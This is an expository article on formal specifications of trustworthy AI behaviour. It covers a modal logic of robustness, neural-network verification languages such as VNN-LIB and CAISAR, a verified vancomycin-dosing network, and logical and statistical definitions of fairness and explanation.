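# Formal specifications of trustworthy AI behaviour and the modal logic of robustness

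## Describing a model's behaviour in logic

A formal specification is a requirement written in a language precise enough that a system either meets it or does not. Programmers have used such specifications for decades to define what software must do. Researchers now write them for AI models too, which is harder because a neural network learns its behaviour from examples, and no document lists the rules it follows. Much of this work concerns robustness, which means that a model keeps giving the same answer when its input changes slightly. One way to reason about robustness is to extend modal logic, which studies words such as "necessarily" and "possibly", to cover "robustly" as well.

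### A classifier and its adversarial examples

The standard example is a neural network that takes an image of a handwritten digit and returns one of ten labels, 0 to 9. In MNIST, the usual collection of such images, a picture has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, each a number between 0 (black) and 1 (white), so an input is a list of 784 numbers. The network turns that list into ten scores, one for each label, and returns the label with the highest score.

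A tiny change to a model's input can change its answer. An input with such a change, usually one found by deliberate search, is called an adversarial example. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, recalls the well-known case in which a small sticker on a stop sign can lead a model to classify it as a speed limit sign.

High accuracy is no protection. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examined a standard network that labels 94.78% of ordinary test photographs correctly. They then allowed an attacker to shift every pixel value by up to 8/255, about 3% of its range. The share of images that the network still got right, whatever the attacker did within that limit, was 0%. Researchers estimate this share by running attack algorithms, and an algorithm can miss a harmful change that exists, so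 the estimate is only an upper bound on the true robustness. (For a score of 0% that makes no difference. For a score of 60% it might.)

For small networks, one can compute robustness exactly instead of estimating it from attacks. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) describes two networks that tell the digit 1 from the digit 2 with similar accuracy. Their developers converted each network into a logical circuit with the same inputs and outputs, then used the circuits to compute how many pixels one must flip to change the answer, averaged over all 2²⁵⁶ possible inputs. The average was 11.77 for one network and 3.62 for the other, a difference one could not infer from their accuracy.

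### Specification, verification and testing

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) distinguishes specification, which describes what computer code should do, from verification, which checks that the code does it. Testing is the easier way to check, but it covers only finitely many inputs, while a proof covers every possible input.

The same division between testing and proof applies to neural networks. Albarghouthi's *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives the specification that any image whose pixels each differ from those of a digit image c by at most 0.1 must get the same label as c. Even if each of the 784 pixels could take only two values, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴ such images, far too many to test. A verifier instead uses mathematical methods to search for a counterexample, an image inside the permitted region with a different label. *Scaling Neural Network Verification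 with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that if the verifier can show that none exists, it has proved the property for the entire region.

Logic doesn't help with a requirement that nobody can write down. For example, an animal classifier should label a picture "dog" exactly when the picture shows a dog. But Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, observes that stating mathematically when a picture shows a dog is extremely hard, and that anyone who managed it would probably have no use for the network. Robustness avoids this difficulty because it compares the model's answers with one another, not with the truth about the picture. Fairness, Bollig's other example, also compares answers. For instance, two loan applicants who differ only in a sensitive feature such as gender should get the same decision.

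### Sentences about what a model shows

Hornischer, who works at the Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy, builds a small logical language for such comparisons. Its basic statement is M, s ⊨ φ, which reads "at state s, the model M shows behaviour φ". In the simplest case the state s is an input image. The atomic behaviours are the ten possible answers, p₀ to p₉, so M, s ⊨ p₂ holds exactly when M classifies the image s as a 2. Two rules build complex behaviours out of simpler ones:

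- M, s ⊨ ¬φ if and only if M does not show φ at s.
- M, s ⊨ φ ∧ ψ if and only if M shows φ at s and also shows ψ at s.

Thus ¬p₂ ∧ p₃ is true at an image that the model classifies as a 3 and not as a 2. The sentence φ ∨ ψ ("φ or ψ") abbreviates ¬(¬φ ∧ ¬ψ), and φ → ψ ("if φ then ψ") abbreviates ¬φ ∨ ψ. So φ → ψ is false only at a state where the model shows φ but not ψ, and it is true wherever the model does not show φ.

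An outside observer makes these statements about the model. When ¬p₂ is true at an image, the model did not answer "2". It does not follow that the model classifies the image as a non-2, since it has no such label, and Hornischer does not credit it with beliefs. This distinction matters more with a language model, where the state is a prompt and the atomic behaviours are possible next words. If the prompt is "The sun is" and the model continues with "hot", then "continues with *shining*" is false and its negation is true, but the model has not denied that the sun is shining.

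Besides an input, a state can also include a set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the generated output, or the choices that went into training. If states include weights, one can ask whether the model would have behaved the same way after training on the same data in a different order.

### Possible worlds and similar states

Whether a model shows ¬φ at a state s depends only on whether it shows φ at s, and whether it shows φ ∧ ψ at s depends only on whether it shows φ and ψ there. But knowing that it shows φ at s is not enough to tell whether it does so robustly. A model may answer "2" for both a clear 2 and a scrawl that is nearly a 7, but only the first answer is robust. Necessity also depends on more than whether a statement is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modal Logic* illustrates this with "Dogs are dogs" and "Dogs are pets", which are both true, though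 only the first is necessarily true.

Logicians analyse necessity using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. Each sentence is true or false at each world. In the simplest version, "necessarily φ" is true when φ is true at every world. A more flexible version adds a relation between worlds, and "necessarily φ" is true at a world when φ is true at every world related to it. In a logic of time, for instance, the worlds are moments and each moment is related to the later ones, so "necessarily φ" means "φ will always be true".

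To apply this to an AI model, put states in the place of worlds and similarity in the place of the relation. Both versions are useful here, and each comes with a partner for "some":

- □φ, "robustly φ", is true at s when the model shows φ at every state relevantly similar to s.
- ◇φ is short for ¬□¬φ. It is true at s when some state relevantly similar to s shows φ.
- Aφ is true when every state shows φ, similar or not.
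- Eφ is short for ¬A¬φ. It is true when at least one state shows φ.

Aφ and Eφ each have the same truth value at every state, whereas the truth of □φ and ◇φ usually varies from state to state. Notation differs between papers. Hornischer writes A as a doubled box. *Robust Classification in ML* (Pichler and Tagliaferri, 2026) develops a related logic and uses a script R for "robustly" and □ for the operator over all states.

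The meaning of "relevantly similar" depends on the application. Two images might count as similar if the distance between them is below some threshold, and two prompts if they have the same meaning. Two loan applications might count as similar if they are identical apart from protected attributes, in which case the fairness requirement above becomes a robustness requirement.

Pichler and Tagliaferri show a handwritten 5 that a model might classify correctly, although small changes to the image could change the answer to 3. In that case, p₅ and ◇p₃ are true at the image, and □p₅ is false. If small changes can only produce the answers 5 and 3, then □(p₅ ∨ p₃) is also true, so the model robustly answers "5 or 3" although neither answer is robust on its own. Such an image is a borderline case of p₅, meaning a state at which both ◇p₅ and ◇¬p₅ are true.

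### Local and global robustness

A sentence is valid in a model when it is true at every state of that model. We can use validity to distinguish two things people mean by a robust model.

A model is locally robust for φ at s when □φ is true at s. Most verification tools check this property, which concerns one input and its surroundings. But a deployed model also receives inputs that nobody checked beforehand. A model is globally robust for φ when φ → □φ is valid, so that wherever the model shows φ, it shows φ robustly. For the digit 2, this means every answer "2" is robust. Hornischer requires this only for realistic images, since requiring it on arbitrary pixel noise may be too strict.

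In the engineering literature, *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) starts from the condition that any two inputs within a distance ε of each other get the same label. In modal terms, if "similar" means "within ε", this global robustness condition requires pᵢ → □pᵢ to be valid for every label i. The paper points out that no non-trivial classifier can meet it. Somewhere the region of inputs with one label borders a region with another, and inputs on the two sides of that decision boundary can be arbitrarily close together. The paper therefore requires agreement only where the model is confident of its answers.

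Even with that concession, verifying global robustness takes a lot of computation. A local check tests whether any input near a fixed one gets a different label, whereas a global check has to compare two runs of the network over all pairs of nearby inputs. For this reason, *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) uses global robustness as its main example of a relational specification. According to Athavale and colleagues, local tools handle thousands of neurons, while the best earlier tool for confidence-based global robustness reached 15. Their own reaches 500, or six layers of 50.

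### The ten-input line

A toy model makes this easy to check by hand. Its inputs are the numbers 0 to 9, which can represent images that change gradually from a clear 2 at input 0 to a clear 7 at input 9. Two inputs are similar when they differ by at most 1, so each input is similar to itself and its immediate neighbours. The model answers "2" on inputs 0 to 4 and gives some other answer on inputs 5 to 9. Let p be the behaviour "answers 2".

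At input 3 the similar inputs are 2, 3 and 4. The model answers "2" on all of them, so □p is true. At input 4 the similar inputs are 3, 4 and 5, and the answer on 5 is different, so □p is false. Working along the line gives the following values:

| Sentence | 0 to 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | true | true | false | false |
| □p | true | false | false | false |
| ◇p | true | true | true | false |
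| □¬p | false | false | false | true |
| p → □p | true | false | true | true |

The borderline cases of p are inputs 4 and 5. At every input on the line, Ep is true and Ap is false.

The last row shows whether the model is globally robust for p. On inputs 5 to 9, the sentence p → □p is true by default because the model does not answer "2" there. The sentence fails only at input 4, but validity requires it to be true at all ten states, so the model is not globally robust for p. This failure is easy to miss because the model's answer on input 4, "2", may well be correct, and nothing looks wrong until someone compares it with the answer on input 5.

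The line also shows which general laws of □ hold for this kind of similarity. Since every input is similar to itself, □φ → φ is valid for any φ. Since similarity is symmetric, φ → □◇φ is also valid. But □φ → □□φ, a law that many logics of necessity include, fails at input 3. □p is true there, but □□p is false because input 4 is similar to 3 and □p is false at 4. The law can fail because similarity is not transitive. Input 3 is similar to 4 and 4 is similar to 5, but 3 is not similar to 5.

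The sentence p → □p does not depend on what an image really depicts, so a model that answered "2" to everything would make it valid, though nobody should trust that model. Trusting the answer "2" means trusting that the image is in fact a 2, and it is even harder to say what trust involves for more complex behaviours. Hornischer therefore leaves the set T of trusted behaviours undefined and constrains it only by general principles. Four of these principles are each plausible alone, but together they rule out any borderline case of a trusted behaviour. The remaining questions are which requirements of trustworthiness can be written as sentences like p → □p, and what follows once they are.

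## Formal languages for requirements on AI models

The requirement that a sentence such as p → □p expresses about a model depends on what counts as a state and on which other states the operator □ covers. Developers of verification tools work with a network's numerical inputs and outputs. Logicians have defined a state as a list of yes-or-no features, a whole dataset, or an input together with the weights of the model that receives it. These choices matter because a requirement that takes one line in one language can be impossible to write in another.

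### Input and output conditions

VNN-LIB is the standard language for telling a neural network verifier what to check. Many verifiers accept it, and the annual competition VNN-COMP uses it to compare them. A file in version 1.0 concerns one network with one input and one output. It lists conditions on the numbers in the input, written X0, X1 and so on, and the numbers in the output, written Y0, Y1 and so on.

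Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, write out the general form of the requirements that such a file can express. For every input, if each input number lies within given bounds, then each output number lies within given bounds, and certain outputs are no greater than certain others. Take Albarghouthi's requirement that a digit image c keep its label when each pixel changes by at most 0.1, and suppose that the label is 2. With xᵢ for the i-th pixel of an image x and yₖ for the score that the network gives to label k, the requirement is:

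for every image x, if cᵢ − 0.1 ≤ xᵢ ≤ cᵢ + 0.1 for all 784 pixels i, then yₖ ≤ y₂ for every label k.

The file contains the conditions for a failure because a verifier searches for a counterexample. The user enters the pixel bounds and the condition that some yₖ is greater than y₂.

In modal notation, this local robustness requirement is □p₂ at the state c, where two images are similar if they differ by at most 0.1 in each pixel. The image c appears in the file only as 784 pairs of bounds.

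Alberti and colleagues find that research on verification has concentrated on local robustness, despite some work on fairness and on changes that preserve meaning. Like Bollig, they point out that it is difficult to write down what a model should do with images or text, a problem that local robustness avoids. They have an interest in this conclusion, since they built a tool to widen the range of properties. But the design of VNN-LIB supports them, because its first version can express little beyond local robustness.

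### Requirements that relate two runs

Version 1.0 cannot express global robustness, which compares the model's answers on every pair of similar images. Neither image is fixed in advance, so the requirement needs names for two inputs and two outputs, but version 1.0 has names for only one of each. Computer scientists call a requirement on several runs taken together a hyperproperty. Another example is monotonicity, which requires that raising a certain input never lowers the output.

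Until recently, users got around this limit by merging two copies of a network into one larger network before verification. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object to this in *VNN-LIB 2.0* for two reasons. A verifier given only the merged network cannot reuse results about one copy for the other. The verified file also differs from the deployed one.

Version 2.0 lets the user declare several networks, each with its own named inputs and outputs. The keyword `equal-to` marks two declarations as runs of the same network. Another keyword, `isomorphic-to`, marks two networks that have the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. In this version, one can ask a verifier whether the model on the ten-input line is globally robust for "2". After a line that gives the version number, the file would read:

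```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X int32 [1])
  (declare-output Y float32 [2]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input V int32 [1])
  (declare-output W float32 [2]))

(assert (and (>= X[0] 0) (<= X[0] 9)))
(assert (and (>= V[0] 0) (<= V[0] 9)))
(assert (and (<= (- X[0] V[0]) 1) (<= (- V[0] X[0]) 1)))
(assert (> Y[0] Y[1]))
(assert (<= W[0] W[1]))
```

Here Y[0] and W[0] are the scores for "2", and Y[1] and W[1] are the scores for any other answer. Operators come before the numbers they apply to, so `(- X[0] V[0])` is X[0] minus V[0]. The first three assertions restrict X and V to whole numbers from 0 to 9 that differ by at most 1. The last two describe the failure, in which the model answers "2" on X but not on V. A verifier would return X = 4 and V = 5, the same failure as in the truth table for the line.

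Roy and colleagues also fix problems unrelated to the number of runs. Version 1.0 had no official grammar, and developers had built verifiers that accept incompatible variants of it. It also did not specify what kind of number a verifier should reason about. Networks usually compute with floating-point numbers, which are rounded, but many verifiers treat them as exact real numbers, so a proof may not hold for the network that actually runs. Version 2.0 requires the user to declare a number type, and a verifier may reason about exact reals only if the user declares `real`.

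Most verifiers read networks in a file format called ONNX, which has no formal definition of what its operations compute. This gap lies outside the query language, so Roy and colleagues list what any network format must supply, including its number types and the function that each network computes, and define the meaning of a query relative to that list. A query is therefore only as precise as the definition of the network format it uses.

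Even the new version cannot express every combination of "some" and "every". Its assertions contain no quantifiers, and a verifier only determines whether some choice of inputs satisfies them all, so one can require only that such a choice exists or that none does. The sentence E□¬p₂, for example, is true when some image is robustly not classified as a 2. This requires one image such that *every* similar image gets a label other than 2. On the ten-input line, one could declare a separate run for each neighbour, but an image has far too many neighbours for that.

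CAISAR, the platform that Alberti and colleagues built, accepts requirements in a richer language, with "for all", "there exists" and any number of models. One of their examples compares two networks f and g that take five numbers each:

for every x with 0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 for all five i: −0.125 ≤ f(x)₀ − g(x)₀ ≤ 0.125.

That is, the first outputs of f and g never differ by more than 0.125. CAISAR translates requirements for nine existing verification tools, and can build parts of a requirement into a combined network to do so. Users no longer have to merge networks by hand, but the verifier still does not examine the deployed file.

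### A safe dose of vancomycin

Alberti and colleagues' explanation for the focus on robustness suggests that requirements beyond robustness should be possible when the inputs and outputs are few and have a clear meaning. Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Vancomycert*, where they trained a small network to choose doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic for severe infections. Too little may fail to cure the infection, and too much can damage the kidneys. Every 12 hours, the network receives the patient's blood concentration of the drug, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and returns a dose. The concentration must never exceed a limit, C_safe, however many doses the network gives.

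No neural network verifier can check this directly. It concerns an unlimited series of runs, and between runs the body absorbs and eliminates the drug in a non-linear way. Sirman and colleagues therefore looked for a requirement on a single run that would be enough to guarantee the limit. In their simplified model of the body, a dose D raises the concentration after a time t by

C(D, t) = D · kₐ / (V(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt)),

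where kₐ and kₑ are the rates at which the patient absorbs and eliminates the drug, and V is the volume through which it spreads. This rise reaches its peak at time t* = ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ), which does not depend on the size of the dose. The peak is therefore κ · D, where κ is a constant that one can calculate for each patient. Writing N for the network and c for the current concentration, the requirement is:

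for every permitted patient state, c + κ · N(c, temperature, white cells, age, weight) ≤ C_safe.

The permitted states have a concentration between 0 and C_safe, a temperature between 36.5 and 40 °C, a white blood cell count between 7,500 and 20,000 per microlitre, an age between 18 and 89, and a weight between 50 and 100 kg. Since κ is just a number, the condition is linear in the network's input and output, a form that verifiers can handle.

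The researchers wrote the requirement in Vehicle, a specification language that translates a single text into both queries for the verifier Marabou and statements for Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They proved in Rocq that the requirement, though it concerns only one run, keeps the concentration within the limit forever. The proof is by induction on the number of doses. Suppose the concentration is c′ ≤ C_safe when the next dose is due. If the interval between doses is at least t*, all earlier doses have passed their peaks, so their combined contribution can only fall. The new dose adds at most κ · N(c′, …), and the requirement guarantees that the sum of this amount and c′ does not exceed C_safe.

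In modal terms, the requirement has the form A(permitted → safe). It involves no similarity relation because it limits the dose itself rather than comparing the model's answers with each other. But it covers only part of the doctor's task. A network that always returned a dose close to zero would satisfy it and leave every infection untreated, much as a model that answers "2" to everything is globally robust. Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well their network treats patients, since they only wanted to show that a trained network could meet the specification.

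Rocq accepts Marabou's result without checking it, so an error in Marabou could invalidate the proof. The theorem's total also includes only the doses the network has given. Any drug already in the blood at the start affects the choice of the first dose but is not counted afterwards, although the same argument would cover it as long as its amount only declines.

The researchers also had to reword the requirement because the negation of "at most C_safe" is "more than C_safe", and their tool, Marabou, does not accept strict inequalities. They required the total to stay strictly below the limit when the current concentration is at most 99% of C_safe. When it is between 99% and 100% of C_safe, they required a dose smaller than a tiny number ε, which they count as zero.

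### Feature lists and a loan applicant

Liu and Lorini (2021), in *A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems*, describe classifiers whose inputs are lists of yes-or-no features. A state is one such list. The sentence t(1) is true at a state when the classifier's decision there is 1, and t(0) is true when it is 0. In place of a single □, the language has an operator for each set X of features:

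- [X]φ is true at s when φ is true at every state that agrees with s on all the features in X.
- ⟨X⟩φ is short for ¬[X]¬φ. It is true at s when φ is true at some state that agrees with s on X.

The operator holds the features in X fixed and lets the others vary. If X is empty, every feature varies, and [∅] is the operator A.

Liu and Lorini give the example of Alice, who applies for a loan. The classifier takes four features as input: whether the applicant is male, is employed, owns property and lives in the city centre. It accepts an application exactly when the applicant is employed and is also either male or a property owner. It therefore rejects everyone without a job. Its decisions for employed applicants, whether or not they live in the centre, are as follows.

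| Employed applicant | Owns property | Owns no property |
|---|---|---|
| Man | accepted | accepted |
| Woman | accepted | rejected |

The classifier rejects an application from Alice, a woman who is employed, lives in the centre and rents her home. The sentence [{male, owner}]t(0) is true at her state because the classifier rejects every woman without property, whatever her job or address. Neither feature is enough alone, since the classifier accepts some women who own property and some men who don't. "Not male and not an owner" is therefore a minimal set of facts that explains the decision, which Liu and Lorini call an abductive explanation.

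Alice might also ask what would have had to be different for her to get the opposite decision. Changing only her gender would reverse it, and so would changing only whether she owns property. Each of these facts is therefore a contrastive explanation, but property ownership is the only one Alice could realistically act on.

To define bias, Liu and Lorini divide the features into protected ones, here gender and address, and the set NF of non-protected ones, here employment and ownership. A decision to reject is biased at a state when the following sentence is true there:

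t(0) ∧ ⟨NF⟩¬t(0).

In words, the classifier rejects this applicant but does not reject some applicant with the same employment and ownership. For Alice that other applicant is an employed man without property, so the decision about her is biased. To require that no rejection is biased, one negates the sentence and asks for the result to be valid. The negation of t(0) ∧ ⟨NF⟩¬t(0) is t(0) → ¬⟨NF⟩¬t(0), which is the same as

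t(0) → [NF]t(0).

This has the form p → □p, where p means "rejects" and □ ranges over every applicant with the same non-protected features. Fairness in this sense is therefore global robustness under a different similarity relation. Alice's classifier violates it at two of the sixteen states, which represent employed women without property in the centre and elsewhere.

A classifier can meet this requirement and still make useful distinctions. If it accepted exactly the employed property owners, t(0) → [NF]t(0) would be valid, and so would the corresponding sentence for acceptance. Global robustness is harder to achieve for digit images because small steps add up. On the ten-input line, repeated moves to a similar input can lead from 0 to 9, whereas no series of changes to gender and address turns someone without property into an owner.

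Whether the sentence detects bias depends on which lists count as possible states. Liu and Lorini allow a model to leave out combinations that cannot occur, such as a pregnant man. Suppose pregnancy is a non-protected feature and a classifier rejects every pregnant applicant. No man has the same non-protected features as a pregnant woman, so there is nobody to compare her with, and the sentence detects no gender bias.

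### Precedents and unknown classifiers

The same logic can express requirements from law. *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) treats a court as a classifier whose features are the factors that favour the plaintiff or the defendant. In its example about trade secrets, a plaintiff won because the defendant had obtained the secret by deception, although the information was available elsewhere and the plaintiff had disclosed it to outsiders. A later case also involves deception, but the only factor for the defendant is that the information was available elsewhere. The plaintiff must win this case too, since the defendant's position is weaker.

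The general requirement is a kind of monotonicity. If one side wins in some situation, it must also win in every situation that has at least the same factors in its favour and no additional factors against it. This requirement relates two runs of the classifier, and the logic expresses it with [∅]. Liu and colleagues prove that a collection of precedents is consistent exactly when some classifier defined on all combinations of factors could follow every precedent and meet this requirement. So logic can also help determine, before anyone trains a classifier, whether any classifier could meet a set of requirements.

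So far the operators have ranged over the inputs of one known classifier. *A Logic of "Black Box" Classifier Systems* (Liu and Lorini, 2022) adds possible classifiers, so a state now consists of an input and a classifier. The box □_I ranges over all inputs and keeps the classifier fixed. The box □_F keeps the input fixed and ranges over all classifiers compatible with what a person knows, so □_F φ means that the person knows φ.

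In their example, the author of a conference paper knows only three things about the program that selects papers. It accepts papers that are significant, original, clear and anonymous. It rejects papers that are not anonymous. And if it accepts one paper, it accepts any other that has all the same merits and more. If the author's paper is not anonymous, □_F t(0) is true and the author knows that the program will reject it. If the paper is anonymous, significant and original but unclear, one program that fits the three facts accepts it because it is original and anonymous, and another accepts it because it is significant and anonymous. No single explanation is correct for both programs, so even if the program accepts the paper, the author does not know why.

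### Datasets as possible worlds

Liu and Lorini's test for bias compares individuals, so it can miss differences between groups. For example, the classifier that accepts exactly the employed owners never treats two people differently because of gender, but if fewer women than men own property, it rejects women more often. Describing this difference requires a language that can express proportions.

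Kawamoto (2020), in *An Epistemic Approach to the Formal Specification of Statistical Machine Learning*, takes a whole dataset as the state. Each item in it consists of an input, its correct label and the label that the classifier predicts. Let p₂ be true of an item when the classifier labels it 2, and let h₂ be true when its correct label is 2. The basic sentence ℙ_I φ is true of a dataset when the share of its items with φ lies in the interval I. The formula for accuracy on label 2 is then

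ℙ_I(p₂ ↔ h₂),

where p₂ ↔ h₂ is true of an item when p₂ and h₂ are both true or both false. With I = (0.95, 1], the requirement is that the classifier and the correct labels agree about 2s on more than 95% of the items.

Another operator restricts the dataset. The formula φ ⊃ ψ is true when ψ is true of the subset of items that satisfy φ. For example, h₂ ⊃ ℙ_I p₂ concerns the classifier's recall, the share of real 2s that it recognises.

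For robustness, Kawamoto uses an operator K that covers all the datasets accessible from the current one. Here these can be the datasets that an attacker could produce by moving each input by at most some distance. From these parts one can build the requirement

h₂ ⊃ K ℙ_I p₂.

It means that, however the attacker alters the images of real 2s, the share that the classifier still labels 2 stays within I.

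The ten-input line can serve as a dataset of ten items. Suppose people label inputs 0 to 5 as 2s. The model answers "2" only up to input 4, so it is wrong about input 5 and right about the other nine, an accuracy of 0.9. It recognises five of the six real 2s, so its recall is 5/6, or about 0.83. An attacker who can move each input by at most 1 can turn input 4 into 5, where the model no longer answers "2", but cannot change the model's answer on inputs 0 to 3. The recall under attack is therefore 4/6, or about 0.67. If the requirement is a recall of at least 0.8, the model meets it on the original data and fails it under attack.

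This kind of robustness tolerates some failures, whereas a single failure makes p → □p invalid. But this robustness is much harder to check than accuracy, which one can test by going through a finite dataset once. A formula with K concerns every dataset that an attacker might produce, and Kawamoto notes that testing it takes an impractical amount of time unless there are only a few such datasets. The formula still defines the requirement even when testing it fully is impractical.

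Kawamoto expresses fairness by comparing two parts of a dataset. The formula

male ∼ ¬male

is true when the classifier's decisions about men and its decisions about everyone else have nearly the same distribution. (In full, the symbol ∼ also carries the variable to compare, a measure of distance between distributions and a threshold ε.) If the decision is only to accept or reject, one common measure, total variation, is just the difference between the two acceptance rates. Suppose 60 of 100 male applicants are employed owners but only 30 of 100 female applicants are. The classifier that accepts exactly the employed owners then has acceptance rates of 60% and 30%. The difference is 0.3, so the requirement fails for ε = 0.1, although no individual decision is biased in Liu and Lorini's sense.

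The opposite can happen too. Suppose that all the applicants in a dataset have jobs and all the women own property. Alice's classifier accepts all of them, so the two rates are equal. But it would reject an employed woman without property and accept a man in the same position. Neither requirement implies the other, so a fairness specification has to state which one applies.

Unlike the languages described so far, a language with the atom h₂ can express that an answer is correct, not only that it is stable. But Kawamoto acknowledges the problem Bollig raised about pictures of dogs, which is that some atomic formulas in image recognition "cannot be defined mathematically". A person or some other authority has to supply the correct label, and the formula for accuracy only specifies how often the classifier must agree with that label.

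### One formula under different similarity relations

Hornischer keeps a single □ and leaves the similarity relation open, so that p → □p can express quite different requirements.

| States that count as similar | What p → □p then requires |
|---|---|
| Images within a small distance of each other | Resistance to attack: if the model answers "2", small changes to the image do not alter the answer |
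| Applicants who differ only in protected attributes | Equal treatment: if one gets the loan, so does the other |
| The same input, with weights from training on the same data in a different order | Stability under retraining: the answer does not depend on an accident of training |
| Pictures of the same scene in different lighting | Resistance to natural variation |

The row on equal treatment is Liu and Lorini's requirement in another notation. For stability under retraining, a state is a pair (w, x), where w is a set of weights and x is an input.

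To see how the relation changes the result, suppose someone trains two models for the ten-input line on the same data in different orders. The model answers "2" on inputs 0 to 4 with weights w₁, and on inputs 0 to 5 with weights w₂. There are now twenty states. Again let p be the behaviour "answers 2".

If two states are similar when they have the same input, p → □p fails only at (w₂, 5), where the model answers "2" but would not with the other weights. If instead two states are similar when they have the same weights and their inputs differ by at most 1, the formula fails at (w₁, 4) and (w₂, 5), the last input at which each model answers "2". So the answer at (w₁, 4) is stable under retraining but not under attack. Widening the relation makes the same formula stricter. If the weights may differ and the inputs may also differ by up to 1, the formula fails at (w₂, 4) as well, because (w₁,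 5) now counts as similar to it.

On Hornischer's account, a state can also include the data the model receives in deployment. This matters for performativity, where a model's predictions change the world it makes predictions about. For example, when a bank starts using a model for loans, some applicants change their features to get a better result. To express that a model withstands this, we can count a state s′ as similar to s if the deployment data in s′ are what the deployment data in s become after the model has been in use for some time. A natural choice for p is then "is at least 95% accurate".

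The relation now runs only forwards in time, so the law φ → □◇φ, which held on the ten-input line, need not be valid. The law □φ → φ can also fail, unless every state counts as similar to itself. Keeping the formula but changing the relation can therefore change which laws hold.

The relation need not be fixed. In Pichler and Tagliaferri's topological logic, "robustly" means "within some distance, however small", and in statistical methods for certifying language models it means "with high probability".

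Hornischer's language has only one □, so combining resistance to attack with equal treatment in one sentence requires either a second box or a relation that allows both kinds of change together. The language has no percentages, and its atoms record only what the model does, so expressing that an answer is correct requires an additional atom like Kawamoto's h₂. The set T contains sentences of the language, but no operator in the language means "trustworthy".

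| Language | State | What the operators range over | Can express | Cannot express |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VNN-LIB 1.0 | An input to one network | Inputs within fixed bounds | Local robustness of one image | Global robustness; comparisons between networks |
| VNN-LIB 2.0 | One input for each declared run | All combinations of inputs that meet the conditions | Global robustness; monotonicity; comparison of a network with its retrained version | Requirements that mix "some" and "every", such as E□¬p₂ |
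| CAISAR and Vehicle | Inputs to one or more networks | All inputs in a stated range | Two networks agree to within 0.125; no dose is unsafe | Anything beyond the verifiers they rely on, unless a separate proof covers the rest |
| Liu and Lorini | A list of yes-or-no features, optionally with a classifier | Lists that share chosen features; possible classifiers | Explanations; bias against an individual; consistency with precedent | Differences in rates between groups |
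| Kawamoto | A dataset | Parts of the dataset; datasets that an attacker could produce | Accuracy; recall under attack; equal rates for two groups | What makes a label correct; how training works |
| Hornischer | An input, optionally with weights or training choices | Similar states, under any chosen relation; all states | Resistance to attack, equal treatment and stability under retraining, all as p → □p | Percentages; correctness, without an added atom; trust itself |

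## Why trusted behaviour is hard to specify

A verifier can prove that p → □p is valid for a model, but not that this was the right formula to prove. Checking that is part of validation, which the AI safety research priorities in *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) define as making sure that the specification and the finished system meet the needs of users, developers or society.

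Better proofs do not help validate a specification. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes that an AI agent attach a cryptographic proof to an action, to show that the action satisfies a policy written in logic. Suppose a company's policy is that its agent pays an invoice only if a manager has approved the amount. If a fraudster deceives the manager into approving the amount, the proof will still be correct. Gabbay uses the term "specification gap" for the difference between what a formula requires and what safety, law or ethics requires, and argues that mathematics, logic and cryptography cannot close it alone.

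### Robust answers that are wrong

Seeing that a model classifies an image as a 2 does not establish that the image is a 2. On the ten-input line, suppose again that people label inputs 0 to 5 as 2s, and let h be true at exactly those inputs. The original model answers "2" on inputs 0 to 4, and a laxer model answers "2" on inputs 0 to 8. At input 7, □p is true for the laxer model because it answers "2" on 6, 7 and 8, but none of those inputs is a 2. Its answer at 7 is robust but wrong, and no sentence about the model's answers alone can express the mistake.

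Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, gives a medical example based on work by DeGrave and colleagues. A hospital trains a model to detect Covid-19 in chest x-rays. The x-rays with the disease come from one collection and those without it from another, and the collections differ in irrelevant ways, such as the amount of space above the patients' shoulders. The model also learns these differences, which helps it do very well in tests. When DeGrave and colleagues made images that combined healthy lungs with background features from Covid patients, performance fell. A check for robustness to small pixel changes could miss this flaw, because such changes don't alter the space above the shoulders.

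One remedy is to add an atom for the truth, such as h, and require p → h. As with Kawamoto's h₂, a person or some other authority has to supply its values. The x-rays also make it harder to define a state. Vandenburgh describes two situations with the same x-ray image. In one, the patient has Covid. In the other, the patient does not, but someone has hacked the hospital's records to make the patient's x-ray match that image. If a state is just an image, the two situations are the same state, and h would have to be both true and false there. To give h a definite value, the state must include the patient as well as the image. But then a neural network verifier cannot check p → h, because it searches over images and the patient's real condition is not part of the network's input.

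One reply is that h can be used without being defined. A laboratory test could supply its value for 1,000 patients, and the hospital could count how often the model agrees with the test. This gives a percentage for those patients rather than a proof for everyone, and even a high percentage can mean little. Vandenburgh points out that if only 2% of patients have a disease, a model that rarely detects it will usually be right, whatever its answers are based on. A model that always answered "healthy" would be 98% accurate and would miss every case.

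### Which inputs count

Whether a sentence is valid depends on which inputs count as states. Hornischer sensibly restricts the states to realistic images, but nobody has a formula for "realistic image", just as nobody has one for "picture of a dog".

The choice of which inputs count as realistic can determine whether a specification holds. On the line, the original model violates p → □p only at input 4. If someone leaves out inputs 4 and 5 because they seem too ambiguous to be realistic, input 3 is similar only to itself and to 2, and p → □p becomes valid. The model has not changed, and the proof does not cover people who write a digit like input 4.

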